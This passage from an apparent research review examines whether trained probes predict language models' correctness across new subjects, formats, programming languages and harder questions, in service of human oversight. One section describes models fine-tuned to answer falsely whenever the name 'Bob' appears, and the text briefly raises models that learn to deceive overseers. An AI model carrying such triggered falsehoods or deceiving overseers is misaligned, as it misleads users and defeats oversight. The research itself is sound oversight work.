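The trivia probe did much worse than the constant on two models and matched it on the third. This fits the pattern of poor calibration on new tasks found in 2022, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found that trivia-trained probes falter on mathematical reasoning. Even the probe trained on GSM8K hardly beat the constant, because a confidence score has little to predict when a model solves nearly every problem.

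Yang and colleagues also trained probes on TriviaQA and GSM8K together and tested them on four other sets, two of competition mathematics and two of exam questions. Compared with training on TriviaQA alone, the Brier score improved in seven of the twelve combinations of model and test set. It improved for all three models on AIME, but for only one on MATH, the easier mathematics set. So the benefit of wider training seen on GSM8K in 2022 isn't dependable, at least for a probe on a frozen model with one extra training set.

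### Larger models

The trivia classifier's AUROC on arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python generally rose with model size, and its calibration tended to improve as well. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that larger classifiers generalise better. They tested only the largest model on GSM8K, so the trend doesn't include that dataset.

Each classifier predicts the success of a model of its own size, which complicates comparisons between sizes. A larger model answers more questions correctly, so its classifier has to separate a different set of successes from failures, which may be easier or harder. A related experiment in the same study varied the sizes of the answering and evaluating models separately, using P(True), which scores a proposed answer. Answers from small models were the easiest to evaluate, but larger models were better at evaluating even their own answers. This supports the optimistic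 reading of the size trend, although P(True) is a different score from the one the classifiers produce.

Larger and newer models don't reliably predict their own success better when simply asked. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 Python tasks before they tried. All the models were overconfident, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them. Within the Llama and GPT families, more capable models were no better at this ranking. More capable Claude models tended to rank better and be less overconfident, though most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several models from the other families.

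This doesn't refute the 2022 trend, because Barkan and colleagues didn't train a classifier and most current models have had a lot of training after pretraining. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that how confidence is measured matters. On TriviaQA, the rank correlation between a trained probe's score and the model's success rate was 0.63 to 0.64 for all three models. For confidence stated in words, it was 0.67 for gpt-oss-20b but 0.32 for Qwen3-8B.

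### Source texts and hints

Kadavath and colleagues also tested transfer by keeping the question the same and changing the prompt around it. In one example, the 52-billion-parameter classifier gave the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" a P(IK) of 18%. When they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%. The classifier had never trained on questions with a source text.

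They repeated this on TriviaQA, whose questions come with relevant Wikipedia articles. Average P(IK) rose when the article was present, and rose more for short articles, where the answer is presumably easier to find. This suggests that the score reflects more than how obscure a question sounds. A control with irrelevant articles would have strengthened the case, because a classifier that gave higher scores to any prompt containing an encyclopedia article would also pass this test.

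The experiment with hints for GSM8K does have such a control. Kadavath and colleagues added part or all of a worked solution to each problem. P(IK) generally rose as they showed more of the solution, and more consistently for the classifier trained on four tasks than for the one trained on trivia. They then gave the four-task classifier two kinds of unhelpful hint. The first kind, the model's own attempts that had ended in a wrong answer, led to lower scores than correct hints did, though the researchers say the models were "partially fooled". The second kind, worked solutions to other problems, lowered P(IK).

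The response to incorrect hints is the most worrying of these results, because a plausible mistake in the prompt can do more harm than no help. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) compared three models' answers with correct context, misleading context and no context. With misleading context, the models often gave the same wrong answer repeatedly, which creates a risk of high confidence in that answer. A good P(IK) should therefore fall below its value without a hint when the hint is wrong, rather than just rise less than it does for a correct hint.

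Later work also makes the drop in P(IK) for irrelevant hints harder to interpret. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that irrelevant text from the same field disrupted models' confidence and accuracy more than text from a completely different field. The irrelevant hints in the 2022 experiment were solutions to other GSM8K problems, so they are the more disruptive kind. The drop may have accurately predicted that the model would get distracted, or it may just have been a reaction to a strange prompt. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models' stated confidence in the same partial reasoning varied with the surrounding context and was lower on average when there was no extra context. Context may affect a trained score in a similar way.

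### Honesty, and the limits of the test

Kadavath and colleagues saw P(IK) as part of the study of honesty in AI systems. They define honesty broadly, to include truthfulness, calibration, self-knowledge, revealing one's reasoning faithfully and not deceiving people. They wanted to use self-knowledge to test how honesty generalises across fields and from easy questions to hard ones.

The transfer table mainly shows how well the classifier transfers between fields. GSM8K was harder for the model than trivia, but it also differed in subject, format and answer length, so its lower AUROC doesn't show how much of the loss came from difficulty. To isolate the effect of difficulty, researchers would have to train the classifier on easy questions and test it on hard questions of the same kind.

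The researchers acknowledge that five datasets are a narrow basis for conclusions about generalisation. They also warn that the methods may work less well on models trained further, for example with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer. In a quick check, the answer probabilities of one such model looked badly miscalibrated. Making them less extreme, by dividing the model's raw scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities, largely fixed this on three sets of questions. The researchers did not repeat the P(IK) experiments on that model. They also did not study a system that has learned to deceive, for which a simple trend towards better self-assessment might not hold.

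Their most basic reservation is that the study doesn't separate the truth from what people say. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate human writing, and the reference answers for trivia also come from people. If a reference answer repeats a common misconception, a model that repeats it too gets the label "I know". On questions where people are right, a classifier that predicts whether an answer is true would score the same as one that predicts whether people would accept it. Their scores would differ where the model is right and people are wrong, but the study had no way to grade such answers.

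## Transfer to new subjects, formats and programming languages

The 2022 experiments left open whether a trained classifier still beats scores that need no labels once the task changes. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 tested this on openly available models, using test questions that differed from the training questions to varying degrees. A trained probe often performs almost as well after a small change of subject, but after larger changes output confidence usually matches or beats it.

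### From trivia to other facts and to mathematics

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested a probe built from trivia questions, first on other factual questions, which are a small change in subject, and then on mathematics. The probe scores a question before the model answers it, using the direction between the average hidden state for questions the model got wrong and the average for those it got right. They computed this direction from TriviaQA for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and chose the layer using 10,000 separate TriviaQA questions, so no other dataset influenced the probe.

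They built three of the test sets from public tables. These questions ask for a notable person's birth year, the country a city is in, or the country that won a particular Olympic event. The two mathematical sets are simple sums, such as "What is 5 plus 2?", and the word problems of GSM8K. For comparison, the researchers used each model's stated confidence and a text classifier, which learned from the same TriviaQA labels but had only the question's text as input. These are the average AUROCs over the six models, with the probe's range in brackets:

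| Test set | Probe trained on trivia | Text classifier trained on trivia | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (in distribution) | 0.78 (0.73–0.83) | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years | 0.75 (0.68–0.83) | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Cities | 0.84 (0.73–0.88) | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 (0.59–0.77) | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 (0.78–0.86) | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 (0.50–0.60) | 0.57 | 0.54 |

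On trivia, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, so the wording of a trivia question is a good guide to whether a model will answer it correctly. The text classifier lost this advantage on new subjects. The probe beat both alternatives for every model on birth years and cities, and the text classifier's average AUROC on sums fell below 0.5. This is good evidence that the hidden state contains information about the model's own chances of answering correctly, and that some of this information carries over from one factual subject to another.

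Two results differ from the averages. For Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, stated confidence ranked the sums better than the probe did (0.913 against 0.835). For Qwen 2.5 7B, the text classifier did better than the probe on Olympic medals (0.622 against 0.586). The comparison leaves out output confidence, which someone who already has the model's answer could use instead.

Some of the AUROC may also come from separating correct answers from wrong responses that an overseer can spot without a probe. A few models sometimes responded "I don't know" although the prompt asked for an answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues marked these responses as wrong, and the probe gave them the lowest scores.

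On GSM8K, all three scores were close to chance. About 160 trivia questions were enough training data for solid results elsewhere, but the AUROC on GSM8K stayed near chance even with more. The test set had enough right and wrong answers to measure this, since the models solved between 10.7% and 44.3% of the problems. Probes trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well, so the hidden states contained a usable signal about these problems that the direction learned from trivia did not capture.

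The researchers also trained on each of the other datasets in turn. Directions learned from the narrow datasets transferred well only some of the time, while those learned from TriviaQA transferred most widely for every model. TriviaQA's questions cover many topics, which probably makes it harder for a probe to rely on a peculiarity of one subject. The researchers compared Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B most closely, and found good transfer between more pairs of datasets for Llama.

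### Near and far shifts

Stacey and colleagues included output confidence as a baseline and increased the distance between training and test data in steps. They trained more than 2,000 probes with their test framework, ProbeDrift, mostly on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. In the main experiments, every probe learned from 1,800 marked answers, and only the source of those answers changed.

When TriviaQA is the test set, the in-distribution training answers also come from TriviaQA. The leave-one-out setting uses 200 answers from each of nine other datasets, which include both questions and summaries. The next setting uses 1,800 answers to medical questions from a dataset called MedQuAD. The last two settings change the task to summarisation, with training data from either three summary datasets or just one. When the test set consists of summaries, these two settings train on question answering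 instead.

Three of the test sets have short answers, about two words on average. The other three, one of biomedical questions and two of news summaries, have answers of about 37 words. The table gives the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), where 1 is the best possible ordering and 0 is chance, for a small neural network that reads middle-layer hidden states:

| Training data | Llama, short answers | Gemma, short answers | Llama, long answers | Gemma, long answers |
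|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Nine other datasets, mixed tasks | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| None (output confidence) | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

For Llama's short answers, the probe trained on the 1,800 labels beats output confidence by 0.06 on familiar data. When the mixed training set leaves out the test dataset, the probe is 0.11 worse than output confidence, and on data further from the training set it is 0.22 to 0.31 worse. For Gemma, this probe doesn't beat output confidence even on familiar data. For short answers to unfamiliar questions, output confidence would therefore have worked better than a trained probe on either model.

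The five settings can't be ranked neatly by how far they are from the test data, and having the same task is a poor guide to how well a probe will transfer. Training on medical questions keeps the task the same, but gives a worse average result on short answers than training on summaries. Which works better also depends on the test set. On CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation, Llama's probe scores 0.03 after training on medical questions and 0.33 after training on three sets of summaries. On TriviaQA the order reverses, with scores of 0.46 and 0.36. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their settings change topic, answer length, difficulty and variety together.

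The main results come from a single random seed and may be slightly too favourable. Repeating part of the work on three test sets with five seeds gave an average PRR of 0.31 in the leave-one-out setting and 0.22 after training on a different task, compared with 0.36 and 0.30 for the original seed. Quadrupling the training set with data of the same kind raised the original figures only to 0.40 and 0.32.

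### Long answers and their marks

Output confidence is not a useful alternative for the long answers, because its PRR is about zero. The probe has a useful signal in distribution, but nearly all of it disappears in the other settings.

Part of this collapse may come from the marking rule. The main results use AlignScore, the automatic estimate of factual consistency, for both training and testing. One of the researchers compared pairs of summaries by hand and checked how often AlignScore scored the same one higher. On a scale from −1 to 1, agreement with the researcher was only 0.32 for AlignScore (interval 0.04 to 0.56) and 0.52 for GPT-5 used as a judge (interval 0.30 to 0.74). The intervals overlap a lot because the check used only 50 pairs.

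When GPT-5 marked the test answers, the same Llama probe scored 0.33 in distribution and 0.08 to 0.14 elsewhere. The researchers then used GPT-5's marks for training as well, on a set of biomedical questions. PRR was 0.69 in distribution, 0.31 in the leave-one-out setting and 0.46 after training on summaries. This loss is still substantial but far from total, so the near-zero figures for long answers may understate how much of the signal transfers. However, this better result comes from one model and one test set.

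### Why earlier papers disagreed

Before ProbeDrift, papers reported conflicting results on how well probes generalise. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) reported strong generalisation after training on a range of datasets and testing on a held-out one. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) found that probes trained on one dataset at a time rarely beat label-free baselines on new data.

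Stacey and colleagues tested a hybrid method from the Vazhentsev paper, which combines a probe with output confidence, in all five settings. On Llama's short answers, it had a PRR of 0.58 in distribution and 0.59 in the leave-one-out setting. It was the only existing trained method they tested, on either model, that beat output confidence on new data with short answers. However, its PRR was −0.14 after training on medical questions alone, and 0.22 or 0.25 after training on summaries. The method therefore looks robust in the leave-one-out test but useless after training on a single dataset.

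The papers also differed in what they compared their probes with. In the survey by Stacey and colleagues, 46% of papers lacked a strong label-free baseline and 61% lacked a strong trained one. A probe can rank new questions better than chance and still be worse than output confidence, so whether a paper reports success can depend on whether it includes that baseline. More than half of the surveyed papers tested only one type of shift, and no two used the same combination of test sets.

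### New answer formats

Srey and colleagues studied how answer format affects transfer. They grouped seven datasets by format into short answer, yes-or-no and multiple choice. They could then test a probe trained on one dataset on a new dataset with the same format or a different one.

The researchers fitted linear probes to 19 types of input. Several are hidden states, taken from one token or averaged. Others are attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. The lookback ratio, for example, compares attention to the prompt with attention to the answer so far. Some inputs reduce the whole computation to a few numbers. One of these, which they call internal variance, consists of two measures of how much the hidden states differ from layer to layer, plus the entropy of the token probabilities.

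The table below shows AUROCs for a selection of inputs. The transfer figures are for Qwen-3-8B, while the in-distribution figures are averages over five models, so small differences between the columns mean little.

| Probe input | In distribution (five models) | New dataset, same format (Qwen) | New format (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
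| Hidden state, last token and last layer | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Covariance determinant (one of its two layer measures) | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Average token probability | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Classifiers that use the best in-distribution inputs lose little performance on a new dataset in the same format. This loss looks smaller than the ProbeDrift result for a single other question set, perhaps because all the datasets within a group here have similar answers. The classifiers lose much more on a new format, where the probe on the last hidden state loses about two thirds of its remaining advantage over guessing and the lookback ratio does even worse.

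Oddly, the covariance determinant appears to work better on new data than on familiar data. A linear probe with only one input can learn little more than whether a higher value makes a correct answer more or less likely. If that relation is weak in the training set, the probe may learn the wrong sign, which reverses the ranking and turns an AUROC of 0.70 into 0.30. Srey and colleagues found that probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same test answers in roughly opposite orders. A probe trained on another dataset can therefore beat one trained on the matching dataset because it happened to learn the right sign. Srey and colleagues warn against reading the improvement as a real benefit of training on different data.

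The same problem could affect the probability-based inputs, since the researchers fitted probes to these too. Entropy on its own had an average AUROC of 0.39 on new datasets and 0.42 on new formats, as one would expect if some of its probes had the wrong sign. Output confidence as users normally compute it has a fixed sign, because a higher probability always means more confidence. This part of the study therefore doesn't show whether the probes beat a score that needs no labels.

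It also makes the result for internal variance less certain, since two of the three numbers in that input are unstable measures of this kind and the third is entropy. In a repeat with Gemma-3-12B, hidden states and attention again lost most of their advantage on new formats, but the ranking of the individual inputs changed considerably. The evidence for this loss is therefore stronger than the evidence that any particular input avoids it.

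### From test questions to claims in long texts

In the same study, Srey and colleagues tested a much larger change by training probes on about 7,000 answers pooled from the seven datasets and using them to score factual claims in longer texts. Three models wrote texts on 500 subjects, including people, books, cities and inventions, from prompts such as "Tell me about the landmark" followed by its name. One language model split each text into separate claims, and another judged whether each claim was true. This gave roughly 500 to 1,000 claims per subject area.

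Here the label-free scores needed no fitting. They include the entropy of the token probabilities and semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning. As another comparison, the researchers trained probes on 256 claims from one set of biographies. The AUROCs below are averages over eight other subject areas, with standard errors of about 0.01:

| Score | Qwen-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
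|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe or combination trained on test questions | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Last hidden state, trained on test questions | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Best probe trained on biographies | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Best label-free score | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Some signal carries over from short test answers to claims in free text, but the best trained scores only match the best label-free ones. Choosing the best score in each group after seeing the results overstates how well both groups perform. The researchers recommend the trained probes mainly as a low-compute starting point that people can later adapt with labels from the new task. The probes take less compute than sampling methods such as semantic entropy, which needs several answers, though token entropy also needs only one.

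Training on labels from long texts didn't guarantee better transfer. A linear probe on Qwen's last hidden state, trained on the 256 biography claims, had an AUROC of 0.78 on that set of biographies, 0.65 on a second set with almost the same prompt, and an average of 0.62 over all eight other areas. The change of subject may not explain the whole drop, because the judge had reference texts to check claims against only for the first set. The share of Qwen's claims counted as true also differed, at about a third in the first set and two thirds in the second.

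Results also varied widely between subject areas. The best probe for Qwen had an AUROC of 0.80 on films but only 0.62 on historical events. Some areas contained very few errors. For Gemma's texts about books, the judge accepted 95% of 637 claims, which leaves about 29 wrong ones and gives the AUROC a standard error of roughly 0.05.

Srey and colleagues also passed Qwen-3-8B's claims through other models and probed those models' internal signals instead. The best AUROC was again 0.69 with the smaller Qwen-3-4B, and 0.64 with Gemma-3-12B. Probing a second model could let people score text from models whose internal signals they can't access. But the results also suggest that these probes may detect signals that doubtful-looking claims produce in language models generally, rather than anything specific to the model that wrote them.

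### New benchmarks and programming languages

Campos and colleagues tested transfer on code, where tests can check each answer. They had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b write up to ten programs for each problem and then judge each program with a single "Yes" or "No". One probe on the hidden state at that point predicted whether the program passed its tests, and another predicted whether the model's verdict was right.

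The test of transfer between benchmarks used LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, and BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that call software libraries. The test of transfer between languages used the same kind of LiveCodeBench problem in Python, C++ and Java. Training and test problems were kept separate across all three languages, so a probe was never tested on a problem it had been trained on in another language.

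The table compares the probe's AUROC with that of a probe trained on the same kind of data as the test set and with the model's output confidence. The language rows are averages.

| Prediction | Change | Probe trained on matching data | Probe trained elsewhere | Output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, verdict | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | 0.639 | 0.480 | 0.552 |
| Qwen, verdict | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench | 0.699 | 0.516 | 0.669 |
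| Qwen, verdict | language | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.643 |
| gpt-oss, verdict | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | 0.507 | 0.478 | 0.598 |
| gpt-oss, verdict | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench | 0.829 | 0.476 | 0.544 |
| gpt-oss, verdict | language | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.536 |
| Qwen, program | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | 0.688 | 0.656 | 0.650 |
| Qwen, program | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench | 0.844 | 0.697 | 0.815 |
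| Qwen, program | language | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.755 |
| gpt-oss, program | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | 0.649 | 0.575 | 0.648 |
| gpt-oss, program | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench | 0.793 | 0.690 | 0.721 |
| gpt-oss, program | language | 0.859 | 0.693 | 0.691 |

A probe trained to predict Qwen's verdicts on LiveCodeBench has an AUROC of 0.699 there and 0.480 on BigCodeBench. Verdicts on BigCodeBench are harder to predict, and even a probe trained there reaches only 0.639, so transfer accounts for about 0.16 of the 0.22 drop. For gpt-oss, the AUROC falls from 0.829 to 0.478, but a probe trained on BigCodeBench reaches only 0.507, so transfer accounts for only about 0.03 of the drop.

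All four verdict probes were close to chance on the other benchmark and did worse than output confidence. Qwen also accepted a larger share of its programs on BigCodeBench than on LiveCodeBench (72% against 58%), although a smaller share passed (40% against 55%). As a result, a much larger share of its mistakes on BigCodeBench were wrong acceptances.

Performance fell less when the programming language changed. The verdict probes still outperformed output confidence on average, by 0.025 for Qwen and 0.13 for gpt-oss, but the result depended heavily on the training language. For Qwen, a probe trained on C++ fell from an AUROC of 0.874 on C++ to 0.636 on Python, whereas one trained on Java scored almost the same on C++ (0.739) as on Java (0.740). A probe trained on Python did worse than output confidence on both C++ and Java.

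Predictions of whether the program was correct transferred better. Between benchmarks, the probes' AUROCs were 0.575 to 0.697, all above chance. But output confidence was also better at this task. It beat the transferred probe in three of the four benchmark tests and was 0.006 behind in the other. When the programming language changed, Qwen's probe was ahead of output confidence by 0.035, which wasn't statistically significant, and for gpt-oss the two were level.

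The information that transferred was mostly about the problem rather than the individual program. After a change of language, all the methods that Campos and colleagues tested, including output confidence, had pooled AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.81. Within a single problem, the AUROCs were only 0.58 to 0.64, so the scores are a weak basis for choosing among several programs for the same problem.

One probe read Qwen's hidden state at the end of the problem, before the model had written any code. In distribution, its pooled AUROC was 0.891, about the same as the 0.886 for a probe that had access to the finished program. When the programming language changed, the first probe's AUROC fell to 0.755 and the second's to 0.779.

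For gpt-oss, the probe on the finished program did distinguish between programs for the same problem in distribution, with a within-problem AUROC of 0.772, well above chance. When the programming language changed, this fell to 0.609, and the pooled AUROC fell from 0.851 to 0.704. The probe lost proportionally more of its ability to compare programs for the same problem than of its overall ability to rank them.

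## Transfer from easy questions to hard ones

People who oversee AI work can mark answers to easy questions reliably, but they most need a confidence score for answers they can't mark. A classifier helps them only if it shows easy-to-hard generalisation, meaning it performs well on hard questions after training only on easy ones. In most of the tests described so far, researchers changed the subject, the answer format or the programming language, and difficulty often changed too. To test the effect of difficulty itself, researchers have to define "hard", and their definitions differ on which questions count as hard.

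### What makes a question hard

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compare seven measures of question difficulty. Six measure difficulty for people: school grade, expert rating, the kind of thinking required (from remembering a fact to evaluating an argument), question length, answer length, and number of reasoning steps. The seventh measures difficulty for models, using the probability that several models with about 7 billion parameters assign to the correct answer, averaged over training sets of increasing size; a lower average means a harder question.

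Llama-2-70B, a larger model, answered fewer questions correctly as difficulty rose on each of these measures, so they all capture some real difference in difficulty. But they rank the questions very differently. On ARC, a set of science questions from US schools, the model-based measure had a rank correlation of at most 0.14 with any human measure (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Some disagreement is expected because school exams deliberately mix easier and harder questions within a grade.

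Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, define difficulty entirely by how models perform. They use item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students at the same time. Here language models take the place of students. In the simplest version, the chance that model j answers question i correctly is

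P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_j − β_i)))

where θ_j is the model's ability and β_i is the question's difficulty. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 27% chance at difficulty 2. Kordi and colleagues fitted this formula to published results from more than 4,000 models for each of six question sets, so no single model's peculiarities determine the ratings.

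These ratings correlated only weakly with most human measures of difficulty. The number of reasoning steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K but at −0.08 on MATH. Harder questions tended to have longer answers on MATH (0.56) but shorter ones on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions (−0.28).

An overseer can label only questions that people can mark, so the classifier is trained on questions that are easy for people and then has to score answers to questions that are hard for people. The model may get many of those hard questions right, and the score is especially valuable there because it could let the overseer rely on correct work that nobody can check. A researcher who defines hard questions as those the model usually fails leaves out most of these cases. Some questions are easy for people but can be hard for models. Kordi and colleagues mention counting as an example, and an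 overseer can easily label such questions.

### The share of the gap recovered

The usual test compares three scores on the same hard questions. The floor is the score without any training, and the ceiling is the score after training on hard questions with correct labels. (People can in fact mark the hard questions in these experiments, since otherwise nobody could score the results.) The result of training on easy questions normally falls between the two, and researchers report how much of the gap it closes:

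share recovered = (easy-trained − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose a classifier has an AUROC of 0.60 without training, 0.80 after training on hard questions and 0.75 after training on easy ones. Training on easy questions then recovers 0.15/0.20, or 75%, of the gain from training on hard ones.

This takes into account that some test sets are hard to rank however good the training data are. But the share becomes unstable when the floor and ceiling are close. If the floor in the example were 0.78 and the easy-trained score 0.79, the share would be 50%, and an error of 0.01 in the easy-trained score could move it to 0% or 100%.

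The fraction of the gap recovered also depends on the untrained baseline. For a confidence classifier, the natural baseline is output confidence. If output confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 in the original example, training on easy questions would recover only 0.01 of the 0.06 gap, or 17%.

### Probes on models that give false answers

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether probes can recognise correct answers when the model's output is false. They fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. The models learned to answer truthfully when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. In the addition set, Bob accepts sums whose first digit is one too high, so the model should respond to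 "23 + 45 = 78" with "false" for Alice and "true" for Bob.

The definition of difficulty varied between the sets. Addition problems counted as harder when the smaller number was larger, questions about cities when the city had fewer people, and science questions when a family of other models had a higher average error on them. The easiest quarter of each set counted as easy and the hardest quarter as hard.

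Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with Bob. The best probe used two hidden states per question, one with "true" appended to the prompt and one with "false", and its AUROC for the correct answer was 0.79. The ceiling was 0.87, from a probe trained on true labels in Alice's contexts, and the floor was 0.53, from a probe trained on Bob's false labels. The best probe recovered 75% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling, compared with 89% when both training and testing used questions of all difficulties. Using chance (0.50) as the floor instead of a trained probe would give 78%, so the unusual floor makes little difference to the average.

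Results for individual sets varied much more. The share was 92% for a question about which hemisphere a city is in, 49% for subtraction and 40% for science questions. It was −276% for a set about who wrote particular books, but that figure is not useful for judging the probe because the floor and ceiling were both 0.64.

The study also tested a method that learns without labels by finding a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on easy questions alone, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including hard ones. Access to unlabelled hard questions therefore didn't make up for the missing labels.

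The design favours the probe in two ways. Fine-tuning gave the model the true answers in Alice's contexts, apparently at every level of difficulty, which an overseer could not do for questions that people can't answer. The probe's training questions also all came from contexts where the model had learned to be truthful. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that a model might instead always rely on a signal that is not the truth but matches it on every question people can check. A probe trained on easy questions could then learn to read that signal, and nothing in its training data would reveal the mistake.

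### Training models to answer harder questions

Hase and colleagues studied a different ability, answering correctly, which they measured by accuracy. In their main experiments, they gave Llama-2-70B a hard question after a prompt containing eight or ten solved questions, either easy or hard. They used the model's accuracy without any solved questions as the lower baseline. They also tried fine-tuning the model with adapters and training linear classifiers on its frozen hidden states, using 160 questions for each method.

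The share of the gap recovered was usually between 70% and 100%, from which they conclude that overseeing AI systems on hard tasks may be easier than people had thought. The intervals, however, are wide:

| Question set | What separates easy from hard | Share recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | school grade | 96% | ±10 points |
| ARC | expert rating | 98% | ±36 points |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | high school or college | 97% | ±59 points |
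| StrategyQA, yes-or-no trivia | number of facts to combine | 72% | ±93 points |
| GSM8K | number of reasoning steps | 79% | ±60 points |

The result for ARC by school grade is precise, but the interval for StrategyQA includes zero, so easy examples may have given no benefit there. On MMLU, the share was 109% for a 7-billion-parameter model, 75% for 13 billion and 97% for 70 billion. For each model, accuracy after easy training was within 0.4 percentage points of accuracy after hard training. The 75% share therefore implies that even hard examples raised the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy by only about 1.6 points.

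Some of the recovered gap probably comes from learning the format of the task. The Llama-2 models had not been trained as assistants. The largest solved 4.8% of GSM8K problems with no examples and 56.2% with eight randomly chosen ones. Easy examples can show how to lay out the working as well as hard ones can. Hase and colleagues reject format learning as a general explanation, because science questions for eight-year-olds also improved accuracy on college questions from a separate set. But both sets used the same four-option prompt, so the easier questions could still have taught the format.

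The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On college questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap, and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

The linear classifier is the closest thing in this study to a confidence classifier. It scores each answer option from the model's hidden state and picks the highest. An overseer would use a high score as a sign that the model's answer is probably right, but accuracy shows only whether the right option scores above the others for the same question. If a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, then in three of five comparisons, classifiers trained on easy labels were more accurate on hard questions than those trained on hard labels for the same money. On MMLU, easy labels were also better when 10% of them and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

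Sun and others (2024) compared models trained to write solutions to easy mathematics problems with reward models trained to score proposed answers to such problems. According to Kordi and colleagues' summary, training on easy problems did not necessarily make the solution-writing models better at harder ones, but the reward models could generalise to them. This is encouraging for confidence classifiers that score a finished answer, since their task is much like a reward model's. It is less relevant to P(IK), which is estimated from the question alone.

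### Training on one level of difficulty at a time

Kordi and colleagues also tested how well models answer questions, but divided difficulty much more finely. They sorted the questions in each set by model-based difficulty ratings and split them into ten equal bands. They then fine-tuned seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on one band at a time and compared each model's performance on the other bands with its performance before fine-tuning.

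Training helped most on neighbouring difficulty bands and helped less as the gap between training and test difficulty grew. When the gap was large, some models did worse than before fine-tuning. Training on only easy or only hard questions did not give consistent gains over the whole range. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024), which assigns difficulty ratings to six existing types of task, had also found that fine-tuned models did best when the training and test questions were similarly difficult.

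Some sets have small bands. The smallest set has about 76 questions per band, compared with about 1,200 in MMLU-Pro. Fine-tuning on so few questions may harm a model for reasons unrelated to difficulty, which could explain some of the losses.

These findings seem to contradict those of Hase and colleagues, perhaps because the two studies started with different models. Kordi and colleagues used models already trained to follow instructions, which have little left to learn about formats. Hase and colleagues used Llama-2, which could gain a lot from any clear example, whether easy or hard. The definition of difficulty may also matter. If school grade has almost no relation to what models find hard, a set of third-grade questions probably covers a wide range of difficulty for the model, while the bottom band in Kordi and colleagues' study does not. But the definition of difficulty can't be the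 whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also found good transfer with their model-based measure.

### Probes on reasoning models

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether the hidden states of reasoning models encode the correctness of their answers. These models write out long reasoning before they give a final answer, and often reach several intermediate answers. Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, identified the intermediate answers and marked each one as correct or incorrect. A probe then learned to predict these marks from the reasoning model's hidden state at the end of each stretch of reasoning.

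The test sets included GSM8K, the harder MATH and the still harder AIME, a US competition for strong high-school students. For comparison, the researchers also trained a probe on KnowLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The table shows AUROC followed by expected calibration error (ECE) for R1-Distill-Llama-8B:

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same set as the test | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.80 / 0.10 |
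| GSM8K | – | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 |
| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | – | 0.76 / 0.28 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 |

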